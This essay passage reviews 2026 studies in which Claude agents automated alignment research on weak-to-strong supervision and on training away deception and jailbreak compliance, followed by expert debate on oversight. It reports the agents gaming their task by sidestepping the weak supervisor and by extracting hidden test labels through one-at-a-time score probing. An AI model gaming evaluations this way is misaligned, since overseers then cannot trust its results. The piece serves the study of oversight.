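Agents have already made rapid progress on one alignment problem with a clear score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

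Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. In another five days, the agents reached 0.97, which is nearly the performance of a strong model trained on correct labels. They worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared its findings with the others. The agents improved faster when the researchers started each one in a different direction; otherwise they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

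One of their methods, which reached 0.78, treats the weak model's labels as unreliable testimony and combines them with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the weak model, which is right 60% of the time on such questions, picks B. The probability that A is better is then

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%

The strong model trains on these revised probabilities. The method then uses the trained model's predictions to re-estimate the weak model's reliability, recalculates the probabilities, and runs the cycle a second time.

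Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and programming tasks. The best one worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried the method just described with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been due to chance. They tried only one simple way of asking for the larger model's opinions, and suspect it did not draw them out well enough. They also warn that the agents tend to find tricks suited to particular data and models.

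The agents cheated in several ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics task, they found that the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one, so they could ignore the weak model. On the programming task, they ran the code to see whether it worked. They also extracted hidden test labels from the scoring system by changing their prediction for one example at a time and seeing whether the score went up. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

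Wen and colleagues found these tricks in a problem they had designed to resist cheating. They could recognise the tricks because running the code or extracting a label is clearly not learning from a weak supervisor. In a safety assessment, the equivalent trick might be choosing a test that happens to suit the system, which a reviewer would find much harder to distinguish from good judgement.

The study also provides some evidence for Leike's side. The agents' ideas were still understandable, and the researchers spent far less time checking them than it would have taken to come up with them. The agents also recorded every failed attempt, which human researchers rarely publish. Those records could help a reviewer see whether an agent had run 50 tests and reported only the best one. Wen and colleagues expect ideas to become harder to verify if developers reward only results, so they suggest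 also training agents to make their work easy to follow.

They conclude that automating research is already practical where the outcome can be scored, and that the bottleneck is moving to designing good measures. They add that a general solution to learning from weak supervisors could make it possible to automate research on problems without such scores. But deciding whether a solution is general enough for those problems would require the same kind of fuzzy judgement that is in dispute.

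Anthropic released a second study in August 2026, in which the agents worked on misbehaviour directly. It covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Claude trained models to do better on public safety benchmarks while keeping their other abilities. The main measure was how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score a method closed. For example, raising a score from 60% to 90% would close 75% of the gap.

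For deception, the best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. It still worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and the trained model also behaved more safely in an automated audit called Petri. The audit result is better evidence than the benchmark scores alone, because a method that only taught the model to pass the benchmarks would probably have done worse in the audit. But Petri can detect only what its judge classifies as misbehaviour, and a 4.5-fold increase in model size is modest compared with the increases that worry Bowkis and colleagues. In its summary of the study, Anthropic acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging".

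Both studies support Leike's claim that agents can speed up the measurable parts of alignment research. Neither involved an agent deciding whether a new system was safe to release, the task that Bowkis and colleagues think will go wrong.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

Some of the disagreement about oversight comes from different views of how hard alignment is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, and Geoffrey Irving debated the subject for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. According to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, they took turns stating beliefs that the other might reject and held up a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky began by saying that aligning a superintelligence was beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

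Irving's view does not depend on the existing methods being good enough. He helped invent debate, worked on the later version designed to handle obfuscated arguments, and co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, which 80,000 Hours describes as a new research organisation working on the alignment of superintelligence. Someone can therefore accept every objection to recursive reward modeling in the Bowkis paper and still think people have time to find a better method. Yudkowsky thinks a better method would also need institutions capable of using it properly, and he does not think they exist.

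Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, has also become cautious about current methods. In the November interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises his view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution during very rapid progress. People would then have to judge that solution, perhaps within weeks, before they could safely test it on the system it was meant for.
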